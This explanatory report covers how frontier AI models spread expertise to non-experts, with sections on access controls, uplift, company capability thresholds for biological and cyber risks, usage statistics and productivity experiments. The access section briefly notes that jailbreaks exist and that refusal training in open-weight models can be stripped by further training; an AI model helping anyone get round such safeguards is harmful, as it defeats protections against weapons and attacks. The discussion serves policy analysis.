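# How widely frontier AI capability spreads to non-experts and how access controls limit it

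## Frontier models, ways of reaching them, and what counts as uplift

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, code and images and can handle tasks it wasn't specifically built for, such as translating a contract, finding a bug in a program or suggesting why a bacterial culture died. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic make the best-known ones, and most people use them through the chat apps ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

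Unlike a textbook or a hired expert, a frontier model covers many trades at once, and a company can serve the same model to millions of people on the same day. A skill that takes a person years of training may therefore become available to people who never trained. How often that happens depends on several things besides the model, starting with how people get access to it.

### Hosted access and open weights

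A model's ability is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so control over it depends largely on who has the weights.

Under hosted access, the provider keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers. Users type into an app or have their own software send requests through a programming interface (API). Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can check the account before the model runs, screen the request and the answer, keep a record, and close the account afterwards. When someone discovers a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get a model to answer what it was trained to decline), the provider can block it for all users at once.

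With open weights, the developer publishes the model's numbers, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer then cannot see what people ask, close their accounts or recall the copies. The downloaded model is still trained to decline dangerous requests, a safeguard known as refusal, but anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason for guarding weights, since their release may allow "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can run and alter them just as freely, which is why the developers' safety policies include rules on security as well as rules against misuse.

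As a middle case, some companies run open-weight models on their own machines for paying customers. Such a host can monitor its customers as closely as OpenAI monitors its own, but a customer it turns away can go to another host or download the model.

### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than comparable people do it with ordinary resources such as the internet. If *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it, uplift is either the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points, or the ratio *p*₁ / *p*₀.

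Suppose a model scores 95% on the written exam for heat-pump technicians. A hundred people who have never repaired a heat pump try to fix a common fault using the internet, and 40 succeed. In a similar group of 100 with both the internet and the model, 50 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.25. Two new groups of 100 then try to fix a rare fault. Two people succeed without the model and ten succeed with it, which is an uplift of 8 points but a ratio of 5. Nobody could have worked out either result from the exam score, because some people without the model found the same answers online, and some people with it had the right answer on the screen but still fitted the part wrongly.

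The two measures can make the same result look very different. In this example, the fivefold rise sounds alarming, although nine in ten people still failed. Where a single success would do great harm, the fivefold rise is probably the more important figure.

A detailed answer does not necessarily provide much uplift. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sorts models into tiers by how much they would help someone make a weapon. A model in the lowest tier for chemical and biological weapons may well give step-by-step procedures with specific parameters, as long as it offers little beyond what search engines and public information already provide, or only minor help to experts. The next tier begins where answers resemble a conversation with a specialist, would be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and let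 the person troubleshoot successfully, which suggests that much of the uplift comes from helping people when they get stuck.

A novice is a person without training or experience in the task at hand, so a chemist with a doctorate who has never grown a virus is a novice at growing viruses. Making a novice competent increases the number of people who can do the task, and the measure is whether the novice succeeds at all. An expert would have succeeded anyway, so the measure of help to an expert is hours saved or quality gained, and the number of capable people stays the same. A model can easily have one effect without the other. For example, a tool that saves a virologist an afternoon may be useless to someone who cannot tell whether the experiment has worked.

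Helping novices with dangerous skills creates different risks from helping experts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, links help for novices to more frequent attacks with known biological or chemical agents, and help for experts to new agents that could kill millions.

### From the model to a result

Five steps lead from a capable model to an effect in the world, and each type of control acts on one of them.

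1. **The model has the skill.** A developer can weaken this link by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.
2. **The person can reach the model.** Price, country restrictions and identity checks act here, as do access tiers, levels of permission that fix which models a user may reach and which safeguards apply. Security against theft of the weights belongs here too.
3. **The person uses it.** Plenty of people with access never think to ask, or give up early. Providers cut this link when they notice misuse and suspend the account.
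4. **The person gets a good answer.** Refusals act here, and so do classifiers, separate automated systems that read requests or answers and block, reroute or flag the dangerous ones. The user's own ability to put a question and spot a wrong answer matters as well.
5. **The person can carry it out.** This takes materials, equipment, time and often practised hands. AI companies have little hold over any of it. In the case of nuclear weapons, OpenAI points to fissile material and specialised equipment as barriers that remain whatever a model can explain.

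Losses along the chain multiply. If four in five people get past each of the last four links, only about 41% of those who set out get a result. This calculation somewhat overstates the controls' effect because the links aren't independent. Someone determined enough to get around an identity check is also more likely than average to persist with a jailbreak.

The last link also differs a great deal between fields. In biology, somebody has to do the laboratory work unless the model runs automated equipment. In hacking, the work happens on computers, and a model with the right tools can do much of it, so success depends less on the user's practical skill and more on the earlier links.

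### Dual use

Knowledge or capability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Biology and computer security are the standard examples. OpenAI writes that biological capability can unlock discoveries and cures but can also reduce the barriers to making weapons. It writes that cybersecurity capability helps protect vulnerable systems but also creates new risks of attacks at scale. An engineer who repairs a software flaw and a criminal who exploits it both need to find it first, and they may ask for help in the same words.

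This limits what a provider can achieve at the fourth link alone. Screening an answer shows its content but gives only weak evidence of the user's purpose. A strict classifier will turn away vaccine researchers along with the people it is meant to stop, and a loose one will help both. Vetting users at the second link lets a provider relax safeguards somewhat at the fourth, which explains the interest in trusted access programmes. These loosen safeguards or open restricted models for vetted users. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists exemptions of this kind alongside its classifiers.

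### Capability thresholds

Providers reserve their strongest safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The research organisation METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one, and nine of them set capability thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds.

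OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical brings a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent" and needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels. Each is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, describes each threshold in words. The main levels for biology and chemistry compare as follows.

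| Policy and level | Who gets the help | What it makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one if the model runs the equipment itself | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full making of a regulated or novel biological one | Not stated |
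| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (also covers radiological and nuclear threats) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
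| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with recent PhDs and millions of dollars | Weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more, without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best models of 2023 |

The novice in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies has some technical background but lacks the specific skills needed. Google DeepMind's policy does not mention novices and sets its threshold by resources, which don't always come with expertise, since a well-funded group may have no biologist. Other companies make finer distinctions. In the policies that METR compared, Microsoft rated a model High if it gave meaningful help to someone with a general science education, and Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person.

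The last column matters because a fixed baseline keeps measured uplift from shrinking as AI becomes ordinary. If each new model were compared only with the one before it, every step might look small even when the total gain was large. But a fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce in an experiment, because the internet of 2026 is full of AI in a way the internet of 2021 was not.

The capability levels for hacking do not mention novices. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. Google DeepMind's level refers only to sufficient uplift with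 high-impact attacks. These levels describe what the model can do more than whom it helps, though a model that needs no step-by-step guidance presumably requires little skill from its user.

OpenAI's model Astra shows that crossing a threshold, even the highest one, triggers safeguards but need not keep a model from the public. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused whatever work on the model did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly with stronger protections, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). The policy that sets these thresholds may soon change,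 since the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise it.

A company's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold is not a measurement of uplift. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This caution is sensible, but it means a company can make the announcement before anyone has seen a novice do better with the model.

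The wording also leaves room for judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The three developers have all issued new documents since, but these still rely heavily on "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe".

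Google DeepMind measures its thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether a release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If a rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is hard to fault for any single release, but Stelling and colleagues worry that if several companies use it, each can point to the others while standards slip for all of them.

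## How many people one model's expertise reaches

A surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, and each new surgeon has to learn the trade from the beginning. In the United States, this usually takes four years of university, four of medical school and at least five of hospital training. Medical school alone costs a student more than $250,000 in fees and living expenses.

Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the weights onto as many machines as it can afford, and every copy has all the model's skills. The copies work in parallel, so one can check a lease in Lagos while thousands of others do other tasks.

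### Copying a skill instead of teaching it

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. If we assume that each GPU rents for $3 an hour and that the training run lasted 90 days, the run cost 100,000 × $3 × 24 × 90, or about $650 million. That is $13 each for 50 million subscribers. The real total is higher because this estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, but even ten times as much would be $130 per subscriber.

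Each use then adds a small cost. OpenAI charges software developers $10 for every million tokens that Astra reads and $50 for every million it writes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. A 1,000-word answer therefore costs about seven cents, or more if the model reasons at length first. A long job that produces 100,000 tokens costs $5, plus the charge for what the model reads.

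Improvements also spread faster. A better surgical technique reaches patients as surgeons retrain one by one, whereas a provider that replaces its model with a better one can give every subscriber the improvement on the same day, without any of them having to study. Providers sometimes stagger a release. OpenAI, for example, released Astra first to customers in a programme called Daybreak.

Books and ordinary software are also cheap to copy, but a book can't look at a reader's own lease or answer a follow-up question. Until recently, that kind of help took an hour of somebody's time. A model's user gets it without acquiring the skill, however, and may be unable to tell good help from bad. Cheap copying therefore shows that a model's skill can reach a great many people, but not that the skill matches an expert's or that an untrained person can benefit from it.

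### Tests against professionals' work

*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced GDPval, the best-known test of whether models match experts. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task asks for a finished piece of work, such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled answers, one by a model and one by a human professional.

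Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons with professionals' work, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these rates include ties, GPT-5.5's score means that graders preferred the professional's work about 15% of the time, not that they preferred GPT-5.5's work 85% of the time.

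Newer models are stronger, but published comparisons with people have not kept up. TechRepublic pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for Astra. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis still uses GDPval's tasks and lets models browse the web and run commands, but its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another instead of with people. It uses Elo ratings, the chess ranking system, and fixes one setting of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the differences among these three were well within the margin of error. Under the standard Elo formula, Claude's 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model means winning about 82% of comparisons between the two. This is strong evidence of progress since DeepSeek's model,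 but nobody can convert it into a win rate against accountants or lawyers.

Results look much worse when work is judged on whether the answer is reliable instead of on a grader's preference. In GDP.xlsx, a test of professional spreadsheet work, models have to follow evidence across a workbook and produce an answer that a professional could rely on. The best score in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* was 38.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Astra scored 22.9%. There is no human score on the same tasks, so these results don't prove that models are worse than professionals, who also make plenty of spreadsheet errors. But they suggest that work can look as good as an expert's and still contain a mistake that matters. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion.

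GDPval's tasks are also well specified and mostly digital, so they leave out much of what professionals do, such as finding out what a client needs or noticing halfway through that the plan is wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that the benchmark's coverage is narrow and that it lacks interactive work.

For novices, the wording of the tasks probably matters even more. Artificial Analysis publishes one example, in which the model has to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The instructions specify which microphones need a split signal, where the drummer's loudspeaker should stand and which instruments need a special connection box. Someone who has never set up a stage would not know to mention any of this. An expert has effectively asked the question, so GDPval results are closer to what an expert would get from the model than to what a beginner would.

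Evidence from ordinary use supports this. Anthropic (2026) studied conversations with Claude from November 2025 and found that the education level of the answers tended to match that of the users' messages. Claude also succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer. The first pattern could also arise because people with more education bring harder problems. Even so, it makes it risky to assume that everyone with the same model gets the same expertise. "Expert-level" fairly describes many of the documents that the best models produce from good instructions, but it is a much less accurate description of the results beginners get.

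### Counting the users

Microsoft publishes the most widely used estimates of how many people use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used it. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) reported that the share rose to 18.8% in the second quarter. In the table below, the Global North is roughly the rich industrial countries, and the Global South is all other countries.

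| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

About 5.4 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, or 65%, are between 15 and 64. In the first quarter, about 17.8% of them, or 960 million people, were users. In the second quarter, the share rose to about 18.8%, or slightly over a billion people. Each percentage point adds about 54 million people.

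The gap in AI use between North and South has grown at every step in percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, but the ratio has hardly changed. Over the whole period, the share of people using AI grew by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South, from very different starting points. The South has around 700 million users and the North a little over 300 million, because about four in five people of working age live in the South.

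Some of the gap comes from internet access, which Microsoft puts at 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter shares by these figures suggests that roughly 31% of people online in the North use AI, against 23% in the South, a much smaller difference. Language also matters. Microsoft links a jump in South Korean use in late 2025 to the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. South Korea's share had reached 40.6% by the second quarter of 2026. Government policy also encouraged use, so the new model doesn't explain the whole increase, but an improvement in one model may well have opened AI to millions of Koreans at once.

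Being close to the developers seems to matter less. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, ranked only 21st in the first quarter, at 31.3%. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%.

### What Microsoft can and cannot see

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age adults who use generative AI from anonymised usage data rather than surveys. The data come mainly from Windows desktops and tablets, and Microsoft scales the numbers up to allow for phones, other devices and people without internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains the method behind the figures for late 2025. Microsoft counted anyone who visited any of 19 AI tools at least once. It excluded people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity a month, but those minutes could be spent on anything, not just AI.

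A user in these statistics may be a lawyer who works with a model all day or a teenager who made one picture in Midjourney, an image generator on the list. The headline figure is therefore too high as a measure of how far expertise has spread.

Other features of the method lower the estimate. The list of 19 leaves out Kimi, whose developer's latest model is close to the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking, and Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Microsoft has weak coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, and it assigns a regional average to countries with too little data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that AI features inside other software are not counted. The switch from half-year to quarterly periods gives occasional users less time to be counted, which may hide some of the recent growth.

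An American survey suggests the undercount could be substantial. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of US employees said they used AI at work. If about 70% of Americans aged 15 to 64 have jobs, those workers alone make up 28% of the age group. Microsoft's figure for *all* American users in the second half of 2025 was 28.3%, which leaves almost no room for students, retirees under 65 or people who use a chatbot only at home. Some respondents may have counted AI inside office software, and some probably overstated their use. Still, as a count of people worldwide who have tried AI, a billion seems more likely to be too low than too high.

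OpenAI's own numbers fit that order of magnitude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), by a team from OpenAI and several universities, reports that the app had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Microsoft's share for the first half of that year works out to about 815 million people across all the tools on its list.

### What people use it for

More than 70% of the messages those ChatGPT users sent from consumer accounts had nothing to do with a job. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, and only about 4% of messages concerned programming. Practical guidance could still include advice that people used to pay a professional for, such as how to treat an injury or handle a tenancy dispute, so the share of non-work use is a poor measure of how much expertise people receive.

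According to Anthropic, computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025, and education was the second-largest category, at 15%. The most common single task was correcting errors in software.

Anthropic also measures where these conversations take place. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country scores 1 when the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. By this measure, Claude use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

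This gap is far wider than Microsoft's North–South ratio of less than two, partly because it is between single countries rather than large regions. The index also covers only one company's product and measures the amount of use, so a programmer who talks to Claude all day counts for much more than someone who asks one question a week. Intensive use therefore seems more concentrated in rich countries than AI use in general. Anthropic found that the index follows income closely, and saw no sign between August and November 2025 that countries with low use were catching up.

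Use was becoming more even across US states. Anthropic estimated that the states could reach equal use per person in two to five years, roughly ten times faster than important technologies spread in the twentieth century. The estimate is based on three months of change, and Anthropic warns that the real pace may be much slower.

People also use AI differently from country to country. Nam reported that users in the South focused more on learning and developing skills, while those in the North more often used AI for shopping, searches and feedback. Anthropic found that coursework took up the largest share of Claude use in the poorest countries. A smaller number of users in the South may therefore be making a more serious attempt to learn, although these figures can't show whether they succeed.

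### Free plans and frontier models

None of these counts separates people who use a frontier model from those who use whatever model is free. The difference in capability can be large. GPT-4o scored 13.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on the same test.

Astra was meant for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to Constellation Research, which did not list the free plan. Plus cost $20 a month when OpenAI introduced it in 2023, and Pro cost $200 a month at its launch in 2024. Free users have sometimes had limited access to the newest model. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, they could send it ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version.

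Relatively few people pay for AI. In February 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Fifty million is slightly less than 1% of the world's working-age population. Counting workplace accounts and subscribers to rival services would raise this share, probably to a few percent. The number of people with regular, generous access to the best models is therefore probably several times smaller than the billion in Microsoft's estimate.

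Users can also pay for more computing power with the same model. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1830 at its highest effort setting and 1753 at the next-highest. Under the Elo formula, the higher setting would win about 61% of comparisons, even though both settings use the same weights.

But free users may not be far behind. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek removed financial barriers by offering a completely free chatbot, which has spread in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus and is increasingly popular across Africa. An October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 1746 at its highest setting, 120 points behind the top model in the ranking, so it would win about one in three comparisons against that model. A free chatbot may not run at that setting, and performance on office tasks is a poor guide to the most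 dangerous skills. For everyday professional help, however, a given level of ability may reach everyone else only months after it reaches paying customers.

### Shared errors and scarce computing

When a billion people use a few models, they have far fewer than a billion independent advisers. Suppose three doctors each misjudge a certain kind of case 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A patient who follows the majority will be misled in 2.8% of such cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Three copies of one model with the same error rate tend to make the same mistakes, so asking all three leaves the risk close to 10%. If the model gives bad tax advice, thousands of people may make the same error on their returns before anyone notices.

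Some shared errors are easier to fix because one provider controls the model. A provider that discovers the tax error can correct it for everyone at once, whereas nobody can retrain every accountant in a country overnight. Users can also compare models from different companies, but this probably helps less than consulting separate human experts, since the companies train on much of the same text. It also doesn't help someone who never suspects a mistake. Shared errors are a good reason to doubt that a model can replace a whole profession's judgement, but a weaker reason to doubt its reach, since a model's bad advice spreads as widely as its good advice.

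Another objection is that copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running them takes chips and electricity, which are scarce. Futurum Research's *Microsoft Q4 FY 2026* (2026) lists capacity constraints among the main topics in Microsoft's cloud results. Providers ration computing partly by price. Microsoft is billing for more of its AI services by usage, and Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying this way for its Copilot assistant grew by more than 75% in one quarter. Chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that such billing "opens up business-funded demand". If companies can outbid individuals for scarce computing, a novice with no budget may end up with a slower or weaker model.

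So far, though, rationing has not stopped heavy use from growing. Microsoft counted 83,000 software changes submitted by AI agents on its platform GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Efficiency is also improving. OpenAI says Astra costs about 57% less per completed software task than its predecessor. Scarcity mainly affects people who want a model to work for hours, and matters much less to people who need a few answers. Even at Astra's full price, a hundred 1,000-word answers would cost about $7.

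## What AI does for non-experts in ordinary professional work

Many people already use AI for tasks that belong to someone else's job. OpenAI classified work-related ChatGPT messages and found that, excluding generic work, 43.5% concerned tasks outside the user's own occupation. The share was 77% among customer experience workers and 56% among legal workers. These figures only count attempts, and measuring how much AI helps requires experiments.

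### The first experiments

The best-known early experiments compared stronger and weaker workers in the same trade, and the weaker ones usually gained more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In 2023, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT on writing tasks with 444 college-educated professionals. It raised the quality of their work by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to put a middling writer ahead of about two-thirds of their peers, and the initially weakest writers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents improved by 30–34%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved.

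*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026; first circulated in 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who started in the bottom half improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the top half. But when consultants used AI for work beyond its abilities, their performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan.

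Even BCG's weaker consultants met the firm's hiring standards. Employers select people with similar education and give them work that suits them, so these experiments couldn't show much about people who lack the training altogether.

### People doing work they were not trained for

Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults in two education groups. The lower-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the higher-education group had completed more than half. In late 2025, each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to read a short report with a table and a chart, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

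Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap by three-quarters, to about 0.14. Less educated people with AI also scored much higher than more educated people without it. The true effect may be larger, because about 13% of the control group seem to have used AI against the rules.

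The task suited the assistant unusually well. The researchers had loaded the report into it beforehand, and the boss's email spelled out the questions, so participants didn't have to work out what information mattered. Of those who used the assistant, 64% copied its text in full into their answer. Even with access to AI, only 13% of the lower group and 21% of the higher group reached the top score band, so results still depended partly on the user.

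In a test further from its participants' training, BCG asked 480 consultants to attempt data-science tasks and compared them with 44 of its own data scientists. Some consultants used GPT-4 with a data-analysis tool, which could not complete the tasks alone, according to BCG (2024). They scored 49 percentage points higher than consultants without it and finished about 10% faster than the data scientists, Businessworld reported. The data scientists worked without AI, and might have stayed well ahead if they had used the same model. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, compare the model to a suit that strengthens people while they attempt a new skill.

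The clearest test of how AI's help varies with distance from one's own field comes from IG, a British financial technology company. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) had three groups of employees outline and then write an article for the company's website. The groups were regular writers of such articles, marketing specialists who didn't write them, and software developers and data scientists with no background in marketing or article writing. Some people in each group used IG's own AI tools, and executives graded the work from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average scores.

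| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

AI erased the differences between the groups in the outlines. In the articles, it brought the marketers level with the writers but did not improve the technologists' average, which was 3.42 without it. With only 78 participants, or about 13 for each average if the groups were equal, the small differences in the table mean little, but the technologists' shortfall of more than half a point is less likely to be due to chance.

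Interviews suggested why the technologists did badly. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that they cut persuasive language, shortened articles too much for search engines and removed lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make a draft sound more like marketing. But Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists pasted in the AI's suggestions. If harmful editing was the main problem, a novice might do better by leaving the draft alone, and a better model would help, but if the drafts were poor, somebody had to know how to improve them.

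### When stronger users gain more

In other studies, AI helped stronger performers more. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Average revenue and profit didn't change significantly, but entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, the more able participants benefited more from AI.

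Evidence on programmers is mixed. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. A later study of data from more than 160,000 developers found gains mainly among experienced developers and little benefit for those early in their careers. The later study is much larger, but the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect.

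*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that skill at questioning ChatGPT and checking its answers predicted who gained from using it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The study asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to teach themselves how language models work. For three days, some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group did better on average in a final exam, but students with little skill at using the model gained little or even did worse. This result needs some caution because the students rated their own skill and were studying the technology they were using, so being good at using ChatGPT may overlap with being quick to learn about it.

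AI doesn't always help experts. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had sped them up. Such a slowdown would narrow the gap between experts and novices without improving what novices can do.

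METR's follow-up study, which began in August 2025, suggests a speedup instead. METR (2026) reports data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first study and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. The real gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR calls the data very weak evidence on the size of the change. The early slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of newer tools. Neither study included novices, so they can't show whether novices gain more than experienced developers.

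### Asking the right question and catching the wrong answer

A model helps novices by supplying knowledge they lack. Experts already have much of that knowledge, so the model adds less for them, which by itself would narrow the gap between novices and experts. But a novice may leave out facts that a good answer depends on, or ask about the wrong problem, and then accept a mistake that an expert would catch.

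An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose an expert working alone gets a task right 85% of the time and a novice 30%. A model's first draft is right 80% of the time for both. The expert corrects three in four wrong drafts, and the novice corrects one in ten. With the model, the expert succeeds 95% of the time (80 + 0.75 × 20) and the novice 82% (80 + 0.1 × 20), so the gap shrinks from 55 points to 13.

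Suppose a second task depends on details that only an expert would think to mention. Working alone, the expert would succeed 60% of the time and the novice 10%. The AI's draft is right 70% of the time for the expert and 20% for the novice. With the same ability to catch errors, the expert now succeeds 92.5% of the time and the novice 28%. Both have improved, but the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 64.5.

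Some work is easy to check without knowing how the model did it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation program must follow. Suppose the program has to match bank payments to invoices. The accountant can run it on last month's records, which they have already matched by hand, with 11 payments left over. If the program leaves the same 11 unmatched, it probably works. If it leaves 40, they can look at a few and describe what went wrong. This test could miss a case that didn't come up last month, such as a refund in a foreign currency, but it is quick and requires no programming.

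Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a task much harder to check. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists half an hour to build a system that predicts which employees will leave a company, using a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data did not record who had left, as the researchers noted in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

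Left to itself, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label the 100 employees with the fewest meetings as "leavers" and then train a program to predict leavers from their number of meetings. The program would only have to rediscover the cut-off, so its predictions would match the labels almost every time, even if none of those 100 people ever left. The user would see a finished analysis with accuracy above 90%, and more tests on the same data wouldn't reveal the problem. To catch it, the user would have to ask where the labels came from.

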